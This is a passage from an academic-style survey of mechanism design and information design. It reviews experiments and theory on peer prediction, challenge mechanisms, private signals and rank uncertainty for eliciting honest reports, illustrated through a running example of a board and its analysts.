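Gao, Mao and colleagues tested that expectation in 2014 in *Trick or Treat*, with 1,988 online workers in the United States. The workers played children who visit a house on Halloween. The house is equally likely to be one of two types. M&M's make up 20 per cent of the sweets at one type and 70 per cent at the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown then asks all the children what they got and pays them by comparing their claims. The instructions stressed that players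 could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check.

Workers played in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They saw a summary of each other's past claims but had no other way to communicate. Each worker earned a dollar plus her average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. The four peer-prediction treatments differed in the payment rule.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that ended in pooling | Games that ended in honesty |
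|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, and pays most for M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 46% on M&M's | about 5% |
| Matching pays the same for either sweet | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Unanimous claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5%, with three players against one | none |
| Unanimous claims pay badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

Under the first rule, the share of games pooled on M&M's started at 8 per cent and rose as players learned. The second rule is the board's rule with different payments. Gao and colleagues hoped that players would find it harder to coordinate when neither sweet paid more, and at first about twice as many players were honest as under the first rule. But 55 per cent of the sweets were gummy bears, and players who noticed this began to claim gummy bears every time. Some said in the exit survey that they did this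 deliberately.

The last two rules stopped most of the pooling without producing honesty. Between 16 and 20 per cent of players were honest throughout, but never a whole group. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random, perhaps because they couldn't work out a better one. A planner who gets rid of the obvious bad equilibria may therefore still not get the good one. (These rules left some bad equilibria in place, such as three players always claiming one sweet and the fourth always claiming the other.)

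Gao and colleagues inferred strategies with a statistical model in which each player follows one of four rules and occasionally switches. A simpler count of players' claims gave almost the same results. None of the rules they inferred in the four peer-prediction treatments resembles always-lie, although always-lie was an equilibrium under both matching rules for the same reason as in the analysts' game. This is somewhat reassuring for Yan's board, since always-lie is the equilibrium that side payments and extra stages can't remove. But always-lie paid these players little or no more than honesty (about $0.94 a round against $0.91 under the first rule, and the same under the second). The players were also strangers who couldn't agree on a code beforehand, whereas two colleagues in the same office could.

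In a fifth treatment, 411 workers played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes no more effort than strategy. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay, because the workers on flat pay also had no partners to coordinate with. The task also took no effort, since workers only had to name a sweet, whereas someone paid a flat rate to grade an essay may not bother to read it. Kong and colleagues add that the players were told only the payoffs, whereas a real surveyor would point out that honesty is an equilibrium. Playing twenty rounds with the same partners also made it unusually easy for players to settle on a claim. Gao and colleagues suggest reshuffling the groups after every round.

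Some evidence also favours these schemes. Gao and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked psychologists anonymously about questionable research practices. Those surveyed under a related payment scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, admitted to more of these practices than a control group did.

### Making pooling worthless

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a scheme for work in which people choose how much effort to put in. It gives agents several tasks and rewards them only for agreeing with each other more often than would be expected from how often they give each answer overall.

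Suppose the two analysts assess many unrelated products, each with Yan's prior. For each product both have assessed, the board pays an analyst 1 if their reports agree. It then subtracts the rate at which her reports on some products agree with her colleague's reports on different ones.

| Both analysts | Agreement on the same product | Agreement on different products | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
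| Tell the truth | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Always report high | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always lie | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Pooling used to be the highest-scoring equilibrium and now earns 0. If looking at a product takes effort, the board can multiply the scores until an honest analyst's 1/6 is worth more to her than the effort. But always reporting high is still an equilibrium. If her colleague always reports high, an analyst's reports agree with his just as often on the same product as on different ones, so every strategy earns her 0 and she has no reason to change. Always lying still earns as much as honesty. The scheme therefore gives the analysts a reason to prefer the honest equilibrium to pooling, but it does not achieve full implementation.

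Analysts can also exploit it if products have a visible feature that is irrelevant to demand. Suppose half of the products come in blue boxes, and both analysts report high for blue boxes and low for the rest. Their reports then always match on the same product and match half the time on different products, so they score 1/2, three times the score from honest reporting.

It is unclear how well people respond to these schemes. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) finds no convincing evidence in a 2020 study of peer prediction for long-term forecasting. Online workers in every group of that study predicted worse than random guessing.

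### Neighbours who know who deserves a grant

Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, used peer prediction in the Indian city of Amravati. They asked 1,345 owners of very small businesses, in groups of about five neighbours, to rank one another on measures such as income, assets and how much each would gain from a $100 grant. They then gave grants to a randomly chosen third of the owners. The average grant earned 9.4 per cent a month, but grants to owners whose neighbours had ranked them in the top third earned between 24 and 30 per cent a month.

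Hussam and colleagues also randomly varied three conditions between groups. Half of the participants were told that a high ranking would improve a person's chance of winning a grant. Half had to show their rankings to the group afterwards. Half were paid for truthfulness under a peer-prediction rule, in which people also forecast what their neighbours will say. The rule pays more for answers that are more common than others forecast.

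In the 2020 working paper, Hussam and colleagues report that rankings became 24 to 35 per cent less accurate when grants were at stake, and that people favoured their relatives and close friends. In the high-stakes groups, the payments more than doubled the accuracy of people's rankings of others, which made up for nearly all of the loss. The payments did not improve the accuracy of people's rankings of themselves. Making the rankings public helped when nothing was at stake, but had no significant effect when grants were.

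These results look much better than the Halloween game's, but these participants didn't know the payment rule. The researchers told them only that people who reported their true beliefs would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two-thirds of a day's wage. The participants also answered behind screens and didn't play repeated rounds in which they could have discovered that pooling paid. The study shows that people respond to a credible promise to reward honesty, but not what they would do once they understood the rule.

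*Paying for the Truth*, an earlier experiment by Rigol and Roth, offers some reassurance that simply telling participants honesty is best can work. They asked Indian farmers about their neighbours and compared peer prediction with payments based on what later proved true. Surveyors explained the truth-based payments in full, but under peer prediction they only told farmers that honesty was best. Both rules improved accuracy by about the same amount.

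In Amravati, the researchers collected the rankings of who would gain most from a grant before they mentioned any stakes. The results on lying and on payments therefore come from questions about income, profits and assets. The researchers checked those answers against what each owner had said about herself in an earlier survey. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error that affected a single table.

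Hussam and colleagues also asked each group which member would have the most accurate information. The members named gave rankings about 50 per cent more accurate than a typical member's. So a planner may be able to learn which agents are well informed about the others by asking the agents.

### Do people trust the right to challenge?

Mechanisms with several steps are harder for participants than peer prediction because each person must foresee how the others will react. Early experiments suggested that people don't look very far ahead. In 1996, Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas tested versions of Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism, which uses repeated reports. Versions with 8 and 12 stages did worse than one with 4, even though only the longer versions made honesty the best choice in theory.

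*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), by Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, tests a mechanism that requires only two steps of backward reasoning. It is a version of the Hart and Moore example in which a seller can challenge a buyer who understates a good's value. In the experiment, 348 undergraduates at the University of Melbourne played 20 rounds, changing partners each round.

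The good is worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer, with equal probability. He announces "high" or "low" and pays half of the announced value, 35 or 10, unless the seller challenges him. A challenge costs him a fine of 25, after which he may buy at 75 if he said "high" or at 25 if he said "low". If he buys, the seller receives the price and his fine. If he refuses, the seller also pays 25 and nobody gets the good. A buyer whose good is worth 70, and who responds to a challenge in the way that pays him best, earns the following:

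| Buyer's announcement | Not challenged | Challenged |
|---|---|---|
| "High" (honest) | 35 | −25 |
| "Low" (a lie) | 60 | 20 |

A seller earns 50 if she challenges a lie and 10 if she doesn't, but she loses 25 if she challenges an honest buyer who then refuses to buy. Buyers should therefore tell the truth, as in the original example.

In the rounds where both players knew the value for certain, sellers did almost exactly what the theory predicts. They challenged 93.4 per cent of lies and only 4.1 per cent of honest "high" announcements, and buyers caught in a lie accepted the new price more than 90 per cent of the time. Yet buyers with a good worth 70 lied in 30.8 per cent of cases, and they still lied about a quarter of the time in the last four rounds.

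At these challenge rates, a buyer could expect to earn more by telling the truth (35 − 60 × 0.041, or about 32.5) than by lying (60 − 40 × 0.934, or about 22.6). To find out why buyers lied, Aghion and colleagues recruited another 90 people and paid them to state their beliefs accurately. On average, the buyers among them put the chance of a challenge at 30.4 per cent after the truth and 58.7 per cent after a lie. The actual rates in these sessions were 9.1 and 85.0 per cent. A buyer with the average beliefs would expect to earn about 17 by telling the truth and about 37 by lying.

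Most honest buyers also held beliefs of this kind. In 72.7 per cent of the cases where a buyer told the truth, his stated beliefs implied that lying would have paid more. Much of the honesty in the experiment therefore came from a preference for telling the truth rather than from the mechanism's incentives. About a quarter of the buyers lied in all of the last ten rounds, and they accounted for 64.2 per cent of all lies. Experience did little to correct these habitual liars, because a buyer who always lies never sees how sellers treat an honest announcement.

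Each participant also played ten rounds with noise. The buyer and the seller each saw a ball drawn from a container, and its colour indicated the right value 95 or 90 per cent of the time.

| | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who announce "low" after a high signal | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Sellers with a high signal who challenge a "low" | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |

Further sessions with 1 per cent noise produced about as many lies as sessions with 5 per cent. This fits the theory of near-complete information, in which a tiny doubt is enough to destroy the honest equilibrium. Under noise, a buyer who honestly announces "low" and is then challenged concludes that one of the two signals is wrong. If everyone has been honest, he values the good at 45 on average, so he buys it at 25. A seller who foresees this gains by challenging honest buyers.

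In the data, though, sellers still challenged most lies, so lying remained unprofitable. Buyers' expectations changed more. The share of buyers who thought a seller would always challenge a lie fell from 42.4 to 25.4 per cent, and the share who thought she would never challenge an honest report of "high" fell from 48.1 to 36.1 per cent.

Aghion and colleagues tried to separate the two problems by forbidding challenges to a "high" announcement. Without noise, this sharply reduced lying, which confirms that fear of unfair challenges had caused most of it, but lying remained common when there was noise. The simpler rule also works only if only one party has a reason to lie.

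A seller who has a noisy signal and the power to challenge partly resembles the employee Yan's board needs. But this seller knows less than she did in the rounds without noise, when she and the buyer both knew the facts. Yan's question is about someone who knows little and receives a noisy signal about an agent's type. None of the experiments described here gives a third party such a signal to see whether she exposes a deception.

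### Buyers who retaliate

Buyers may also refuse a new price out of anger. In the Melbourne game, a buyer caught in a lie would have to give up 45 to cost the seller 75, or 60 cents for each dollar of damage. Aghion and colleagues deliberately made retaliation this expensive. They cite an earlier experiment by Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening, in which buyers were willing to pay an estimated 17 to 46 cents to cost a seller a dollar after a justified challenge. If sellers expect retaliation, they may let lies pass, and buyers then no longer face the threat that was supposed to keep them honest.

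In a 2021 paper, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening traced the retaliation to the large fines that such mechanisms rely on. They designed another mechanism that accounted for people's desire to retaliate, and it achieved high rates of honest reporting.

In 2023 Yi-Chun Chen, Richard Holden, Takashi Kunimoto, Yifei Sun and Wilkening tested a different repair, a two-stage mechanism in which both parties first report simultaneously. In theory it still works when the parties have small doubts about the facts, and in the laboratory it performed well both with and without noise. The Melbourne results are therefore evidence against one way of arranging challenges, and multi-stage mechanisms can do better when their designers account for how people reason and what makes them angry.

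### Learning what the others want

Two further experiments varied what participants knew about each other's preferences. Both gave them true information rather than signals that might be wrong.

In a 2007 auction experiment, James Andreoni, Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim varied how much bidders knew about their rivals' valuations. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, a bidder who knows that her rivals have low valuations should bid less. In a second-price auction, the information should make no difference, because bidding her true valuation is best regardless of what she knows about them. The results strongly supported the theory overall, but those from the second-price auctions also suggested spiteful bidding.

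In a second-price auction, knowing a rival's valuation makes it less risky to bid out of spite. Suppose a collector who values a painting at 4 learns that her rival values it at 10 and will bid that much. She can bid 9 without any risk of winning, and he then pays 9 instead of 4. If she had to guess his valuation, the same bid might win her the painting at a price above what it is worth to her. This matters for a planner who hopes to give a signal to an agent who will be honest whatever the others do, because a bidder in a second-price auction is such an agent only if she doesn't care how much her rival pays.

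Joana Pais and Ágnes Pintér found a similar problem in 2008 in an experiment on school matching. They compared three ways of assigning places from the rankings that participants submit. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills as many places as possible from first choices, an applicant who ranks a popular school first and is rejected can lose her second choice as well, so she may gain by misreporting. Under the other two, top trading cycles and Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance, an applicant can never do better than submitting her true ranking, whatever she knows about the others.

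Participants were nevertheless much more likely to be truthful when they knew nothing about the others' payoffs, which suggests that information about others can lead people to lie even where it gives them no reason to. Top trading cycles was the least sensitive to what participants knew. It produced about as much truthfulness as deferred acceptance and more efficient matches than either of the other mechanisms.

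## 2013 to 2024: choosing what agents know

In the work described so far, the planner writes the rules and takes what the agents know as given. From about 2013, a growing literature on information design studied the reverse problem, in which the game is fixed and a designer chooses what to tell the players. Yan's problem combines the two, because the planner controls the mechanism and can also change what agents know by sending signals.

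Yan argues that extra information may eliminate undesired equilibria by further constraining each agent. Whether it does depends on which set of outcomes one considers, a distinction Bergemann and Morris worked out.

### Outcomes when agents know at least a given amount

Suppose an economist knows the least that each player in a game could know, but not what else the players may have found out. Which outcomes should she consider possible? Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, answer this by imagining a designer who can see everything, including each player's type tᵢ and the state ω, which stands for any other facts that affect payoffs. She privately recommends an action aᵢ to each player. Her rule for choosing recommendations is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying:

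E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω) | tᵢ, aᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, ω) | tᵢ, aᵢ]

for every player, type, recommendation aᵢ and alternative aᵢ′. These rules cover every equilibrium that the players could reach with any additional information. A message matters only through the action it leads to, so the designer may as well send the name of the action.

A two-firm example in *Information Design*, adapted from Bergemann and Morris (2019), shows what happens when the players start out knowing more. The market is equally likely to be good or bad. Investing earns a firm 0.55 in a good market and loses it 1 in a bad one, and each firm gets an extra 0.1 if both invest. Staying out earns nothing. A government that can observe the market wants as much investment as possible.

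If the firms know nothing about the market, the government can recommend that both invest whenever the market is good, and also with probability p when it is bad. A firm that receives this recommendation obeys if

½ × 0.65 − ½ × 0.9p ≥ 0,

so p can be as high as 0.72.

Now suppose both firms first see a public forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time. The government can choose a different probability after each forecast, but each firm must be willing to obey after either one:

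0.8 × 0.65 − 0.2 × 0.9p₁ ≥ 0 after a good forecast, and

0.2 × 0.65 − 0.8 × 0.9p₂ ≥ 0 after a bad one.

The first condition holds even at p₁ = 1, but the second limits p₂ to 0.18. Over both forecasts, the firms invest in a bad market at most 34 per cent of the time. The average of the two new conditions is the old condition, so any rule that meets both would also have worked without the forecast, but many rules that worked without it now fail one of them. If the firms knew the state of the market, the only possible outcome would be to invest when it is good and stay out when it is bad.

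Bergemann and Morris prove that more information shrinks the set in this way in every game. They define "more" by what each player knows individually, rather than by what the players know together. Suppose two partners each hold a coin, and demand is high exactly when the coins show the same side. Together the partners know the level of demand, but neither can learn anything about it from their own coin alone. The set of possible outcomes is therefore the same as if they had no coins.

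In a game where players have exactly the specified information and no more, adding to that information can remove one equilibrium and create another that was impossible before. Without a forecast or a government, the two firms have only one equilibrium, in which neither invests, because investing would lose a firm at least 0.125 on average. With the forecast, each firm expects at least 0.8 × 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.24 from investing after good news, so both invest then and stay out otherwise.

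Extra information can also increase the number of equilibria. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to invest in a market. If the market is good, each firm earns 2 when both invest, but a firm that invests alone loses 1. If the market is bad, any firm that invests loses 10. Uninformed firms never invest. If both learn that the market is good, they may both invest or both stay out, so there are two equilibria instead of one.

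Bergemann and Morris trace the difference to two effects. Information adds constraints, because a player must be willing to take her action after each thing she might learn, but it also lets her vary her action with what she learns. A Bayes correlated equilibrium already allows for any additional information, so only the first effect remains. Yan's planner faces both, because she wants to know which equilibria her mechanism has after a particular agent receives a particular signal. A signal that removes a bad equilibrium could also introduce a new one.

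### Private signals that leave one choice

A designer who recommends actions assumes that players will follow her recommendations, but there may be another equilibrium in which they ignore her. *What it is to Obey* (2026) proves that a designer can always use only recommendations without loss only if she assumes that players choose her preferred equilibrium. A more cautious designer may have to send other messages.

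*Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) studies a designer who expects the worst equilibrium. Its main example is another investment game. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva had solved a version with identical players in *On Information Design in Games*, but here the players differ. The market is again equally likely to be good or bad, and staying out earns nothing.

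| | Bad market | Good market |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 invests alone | −7 | 2 |
| Firm 1 invests and so does firm 2 | −4 | 5 |
| Firm 2 invests alone | −8 | 1 |
| Firm 2 invests and so does firm 1 | −5 | 4 |

If the firms would follow recommendations, the designer could tell firm 1 to always invest, and firm 2 to invest in every good market and four-fifths of bad ones. On average, 1.9 firms would invest. But the firms could also settle on never investing. If firm 1 expects firm 2 not to invest, its expected payoff from investing is ½ × 2 − ½ × 7 = −2.5. Firm 2's expected payoff from investing alone is even lower.

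A public announcement does not solve this problem. Suppose the designer announces "bad" in four out of seven bad markets and otherwise says nothing. When she is silent, the market is good with probability 0.7. Firm 1 then expects −0.7 from investing alone and 2.3 from investing with firm 2. Firm 2 expects −1.7 from investing alone and 1.3 from investing with firm 1. So when the designer is silent, there is still a bad equilibrium in which neither firm invests, as well as a good one in which both do.

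The designer can remove the bad equilibrium by privately sending each firm a whole number whenever she makes no announcement. The firms know how she chooses the numbers, but each sees only its own. The method below is Morris and colleagues', with rounder figures.

In 1 per cent of the silent cases, all of them in good markets, she sends both firms the number 1.

In the remaining cases, she draws a starting number m from 0, 1, 2 and so on, each 0.01 per cent less likely than the one before. She then puts the firms in a random order, with a two-in-three chance that firm 1 comes first. The first firm receives m + 1 and the other receives m + 2.

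A firm that receives the number 1 is almost certain that the market is good, because the first case is at least 150 times as likely as the second to produce that number for either firm. It invests regardless of what it expects the other firm to do.

A firm that receives the number 2 can infer almost nothing about whether it came second, in which case the other firm has 1, or first, in which case the other has 3. Firm 1 therefore thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that firm 2 has the number 1 and will invest. Investing alone would give firm 1 about −0.73 (slightly less than before, because the first case already accounts for some of the good markets), and firm 2's investment would add 3. Even if firm 2 stays out whenever it has the number 3, firm 1 expects −0.73 + 3 × 1/3 = 0.27, so it invests. Firm 2 would get −1.73 alone, but it thinks there is a two-in-three chance that firm 1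 has the number 1, so it expects −1.73 + 3 × 2/3 = 0.27 and invests too.

Either firm therefore invests if it receives 2. The same reasoning applies to a firm that receives 3, since it knows that a firm with 2 will invest, and so on for every higher number. Investing is therefore the only rationalizable choice whenever nothing is announced. If "bad" is announced, staying out is better whatever the other firm does.

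Here the designer uses a small doubt to remove a bad equilibrium, whereas small doubts created bad equilibria in the results on near-complete information. A firm that receives the number 5,000 knows that both firms will have high numbers, but it invests because of what a firm with the number 1 would do. The argument requires players to reason through thousands of steps, far more than people manage in experiments.

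### Sequential obedience

Morris and colleagues show how far the method extends in binary-action supermodular games, in which each player chooses between a low and a high action, and the high action never becomes less attractive as more of the others choose it. The worst equilibrium for the designer is the one with the fewest high actions. They assume that in some state the high action is dominant for everyone.

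Their condition, sequential obedience, concerns the order in which players might be persuaded. For each state, the designer chooses at random which players should take the high action and puts them in a random order γ. Write ν(γ, ω) for the probability of order γ and state ω, and dᵢ(γ, ω) for what player i gains by choosing the high action if only the players ahead of her in γ choose it. Every player who is ever in the order must satisfy

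Σ ν(γ, ω)·dᵢ(γ, ω) > 0,

where the sum covers all states and all orders that include her. In the investment game, an order with firm 1 first two times in three satisfies this condition for both firms.

An outcome that the designer can make the worst equilibrium must satisfy both sequential obedience and ordinary obedience. These two conditions are also sufficient if all players choose the high action with some probability in the state where it is dominant. For an outcome to be the only equilibrium, Morris and colleagues also require a reversed version of sequential obedience, in which players start from the high action and switch to the low one.

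The argument that sequential obedience is necessary starts with every player choosing the low action. Players then switch to the high action one at a time, whenever switching strictly benefits them. In a supermodular game, this process ends at the equilibrium with the fewest high actions. The order of switching satisfies sequential obedience because each player gained by switching when only those before her had switched.

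This certainty reduces how much investment the designer can get. In the example, the average number of firms investing can approach but not reach 1.5, compared with 1.9 if the firms could be trusted to obey. The limit comes from adding up the firms' gains as they switch to investing one after the other. In a good market the total is 2 + 4 = 6 if firm 1 moves first and 1 + 5 = 6 if firm 2 does, and in a bad market it is −12 either way. The designer can have both firms invest in bad markets only as long as the average total stays positive. Good markets contribute ½ × 6 = 3, so both firms can invest in bad markets with a total probability of less than 3/12, which is half of all bad markets. Morris and colleagues extend this calculation to many games where the total doesn't depend on the order of moves, provided the players aren't too different from each other. In the designer's best plan for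 these games, all players take the same action, even though their costs differ.

The loss may disappear if the designer can send information over time. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024), in *Informational Puts*, consider players who repeatedly choose between two actions. The designer stays silent while they choose the action she prefers, and releases inconclusive public information if they start to switch away from it. The largest equilibrium she could induce then becomes the only one.

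All of these designers can make their messages depend on the state, but Yan's board has to learn the state from its analysts. The board could start a similar chain of reasoning by sometimes promising an analyst a large bonus for reporting "high", but the chain would also lead analysts who have seen low demand to report "high".

### Workers who do not know their rank

A planner who controls payments can herself create the type with a dominant action. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, study an employer who sees only whether a team's project succeeds. She promises each worker a bonus if it does, and wants the only equilibrium to be the one in which everyone works.

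In their simplest example, the project succeeds if two workers both complete their tasks. A worker who works always completes his task, and one who shirks completes it with some probability, here 1/2. Working costs him 1. If he is sure that his colleague will work, a bonus b for success makes him willing to work when b − 1 ≥ b/2, so the bonus must be at least 2. If he is sure that his colleague will shirk, it must be at least 4, because his effort then raises the chance of success only from 1/4 to 1/2.

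Offering each worker slightly more than 2 creates an equilibrium in which both work, but also one in which both shirk. If bonuses are public, the cheapest way to remove the second equilibrium is to offer one worker slightly more than 4, so that he works whatever the other does, and the other slightly more than 2. The bonuses total about 6, and two identical workers receive very different pay. Eyal Winter found in 2004 that public contracts always require such discrimination when workers' efforts reinforce each other.

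Private contracts are cheaper. A worker who thinks his colleague is equally likely to work or shirk needs a bonus of 1 ÷ (½ × ½ + ½ × ¼) ≈ 2.67. Suppose the employer picks one of these three pairs of bonuses at random and tells each worker only his own. (Each bonus must be slightly higher than shown.)

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 4 | 2.67 | 6.67 |
| Second pair | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
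| Third pair | 2.67 | 2 | 4.67 |

Worker 1 works if he is offered 4. If worker 2 is offered 2.67, he thinks there is an even chance that worker 1 has been offered 4, so he works. Worker 1 then works for 2.67 too, because there is an even chance that worker 2 has also been offered 2.67. Worker 2 then works for 2, since he can infer that worker 1 has been offered 2.67. The two offers total about 5.56 on average.

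Longer chains of this kind lower the employer's cost further, towards 5.33, and both workers almost always receive about 2.67. Halac and colleagues prove that no scheme can cost the employer less than 5.33, and that identical workers should receive the same bonus and be equally uncertain about their rank. Reassurance lowers a worker's required bonus most when he is pessimistic about his colleague, so reassuring both workers a little is better than reassuring one completely. If the workers' costs differ, the one with the higher cost receives a larger bonus, but it is a smaller multiple of his cost.

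Morris and colleagues derive the same result from sequential obedience. With public contracts, each worker must be willing to work at a known place in a fixed order. With private contracts, he only has to be willing on average over a random order, which is an easier condition to satisfy. The employer can start the chain with a large bonus, which costs her almost nothing because she offers it so rarely.

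The scheme depends on the workers not comparing their offers. Halac and colleagues show that if workers can prove to each other what they have been promised, the employer can do no better than with public contracts. They suggest this may be one reason many American employers forbid staff to discuss pay. Similarly, a planner who removes a bad equilibrium by controlling what agents know may have to stop them from sharing that information with each other.

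### Knowing how many agents there are of each type

*Efficient Allocations in Economies with Asymmetric Information* (Boukouras and Koufopoulos, 2015) assumes that everyone knows exactly how many agents there are of each type, but not who they are. Its example is a shop that has lost its record of who placed each prepaid order but still knows what the orders were.

Michael Spence's 1973 model of education illustrates the idea. Low-productivity workers produce 1 and high-productivity workers produce 2. A unit of education makes nobody more productive, but it costs low-productivity workers 1 and high-productivity workers only 1/2. In Spence's model, high-productivity workers buy education to prove their type, which wastes the cost. A planner who knows how many workers are of each type can avoid this waste by asking workers for their types and comparing the reported totals with the true numbers.

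| Worker reports | If the totals are right | If the totals are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low productivity | wage of 1 | wage of 1 |
| High productivity | wage of 2 | wage of 1.75, but must take one unit of education |

A high-productivity worker does best to tell the truth whatever the others report. Lying earns her 1, while honesty earns her 2 if the totals are then right and 1.75 − 0.5 = 1.25 if they are wrong. Low-productivity workers can therefore expect high-productivity workers to be honest. If a low-productivity worker claims to be highly productive, the totals will be wrong and he will earn 1.75 − 1 = 0.75, so he prefers to tell the truth and earn 1. Honesty is the only equilibrium, and nobody takes any education.

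The penalty for wrong totals has to be mild. Suppose there is one worker of each kind and the planner pays both nothing if the totals are wrong. If the high-productivity worker expects her colleague to claim high productivity too, she will claim low productivity and get 1, because telling the truth would leave her with nothing. Given her claim, he gets 2 by lying and would get nothing by telling the truth, since both would then have claimed low productivity. The swapped claims are therefore an equilibrium, and the planner can't detect the lies because the totals are right.

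This is a relabelling deception, like the one in which the analysts always lie. The harsh penalty sustains it by punishing whoever stops lying first. Under the milder scheme, the productive worker would rather expose the lie and earn 1.25 than cover for it and earn 1.

Boukouras and Koufopoulos prove that a planner can do this for any efficient allocation that treats agents of the same type alike, as long as any two types differ in how readily they would trade one good for another. In an efficient allocation, at least one type envies nobody, since otherwise some agents could swap what they have and all be better off. The planner can remove that type and repeat the argument, which ranks all the types by envy. She works upwards from the bottom of the ranking, one type at a time. If the right number of agents claim to be that type, they receive what she intended for them and leave. If not, she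 stops and offers everyone still present a menu on which each remaining type likes a different item best. Agents of higher types prefer their own item on this menu to the lower type's allocation, so they won't pose as the lower type to hide another agent's lie.

Exact totals are much more informative than Yan's signals because they rule out most type profiles. With only two agents, each can work out the other's type from the totals and her own type. Even this information would not help Yan's board. Its analysts want only money, so no menu could separate the two types.

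In large groups the planner might estimate the totals from the probability of each type, as an insurer does with accidents, but the estimate would be too imprecise for the scheme above, which treats an error of one as a lie. If 10,000 people are each equally likely to be of either type, the number of one type will typically differ from 5,000 by about 50. In *Information Aggregation and Adverse Selection*, Boukouras and Koufopoulos (2011) extend the result to totals known with a little noise. They also find that when each agent's allocation depends only on his own type, the agents needn't know the totals themselves, as long as they know that the planner does.

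### What agents would pay to find out

A planner who chooses what to tell agents must also consider what they might learn on their own. *Informationally Simple Incentives* (Gleyze and Pernoud, 2023) studies agents who can spend resources to learn about their own preferences and other people's. It calls a mechanism informationally simple if it gives nobody a reason to learn about the others. Apart from exceptional cases, this requires a separability condition that most mechanisms fail.

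Even a second-price auction can fail it. Suppose a painting is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 to a collector, and an expert charges 1 to tell her which. Her rival is equally likely to bid 4 or 12. If she hires the expert, she wins one time in four and gains 6 when she does, so her expected profit after the fee is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If she doesn't, she bids the average value of 5, wins half the time at a price of 4, and again expects 0.5.

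Now suppose she can learn her rival's bid first. If it is 12, she can't profit from winning, so she saves the expert's fee. If it is 4, she hires the expert and expects ½ × 6 − 1 = 2. Her overall expectation rises from 0.5 to 1, so she would pay up to 0.5 to learn his bid. Once she knows her valuation, bidding it is best whatever he does, but his bid affects whether her valuation is worth learning. Gleyze and Pernoud find that, for this reason, honesty can be a dominant strategy in the larger game, where agents also choose what to learn, only if the mechanism is informationally simple.

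The board's payment rule gives its analysts a more direct reason to investigate each other. An analyst with an honest colleague matches his report two times in three. If she knew what he had seen, she would match it every time, so she would pay up to 1/3 to find out. A tip that was right three times in four would be worth 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12 to her. In either case she would report what she had learned about him, as with the earlier note, and the board would not find out what she had seen.

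## Who has to observe the signal

Yan's solution is to give the tip about the junior analyst to someone who gains nothing by matching his report. In Yan's full example, the firm's chief executive receives a noisy signal of what the junior analyst has seen. She values investing at 9, the status quo at 6 and leaving the market at 3, minus whatever the firm pays the analysts. The board's rule therefore gives her these payoffs:

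| Reported profile | Firm's action | Pay of each analyst | Chief executive's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | invest | 1 | 7 |
| HL | status quo | 0 | 6 |
| LH | exit | 0 | 3 |
| LL | exit | 1 | 1 |

(Yan's example also has a fourth employee, a compliance officer, who does not receive the signal.)

Without a signal, the chief executive can't expose always-lie. Swapping H and L leaves the prior unchanged, so any proposal that would profit her under the lie would profit her just as much under honesty. With a signal she may be able to expose it, depending on who else sees the signal, and above all on whether the board does. The comparison below applies Yan's payoffs and prior to five assumptions about who sees what. The comparison is new, as are the calculations unless a source is named.

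### The chief executive and the board see it

Suppose the signal is either "high" or "low", and is right about the junior analyst three times in four, whichever sign he has seen. The analysts don't see it. Bayes' rule gives the chief executive these beliefs:

| True profile | After "high" | After "low" |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| HL | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| LH | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| LL | 1/6 | 1/2 |

After a "high" signal, she can propose to swap the outcomes for HH and LL, so that the firm invests if both analysts report low and leaves if both report high. If the analysts are honest, she loses 6 with probability 1/2 and gains 6 with probability 1/6, an average loss of 2. If they always lie, they report HH as LL and LL as HH, so she gains 6 with probability 1/2 and loses 6 with probability 1/6, an average gain of 2. The proposal therefore passes the honesty test and benefits her if the analysts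 lie.

After "low", she proposes to swap the outcomes for HL and LH instead. This loses her 1/2 on average if the analysts are honest and gains her 1/2 if they always lie. So always lying is not an equilibrium after either signal.

The same proposals work at any accuracy above one half, and the margins grow with accuracy. Yan points out that in his examples the planner doesn't need to know exactly how accurate the signal is. This is an advantage over the side bets of the 1990s, where an error of two percentage points could reverse the effect.

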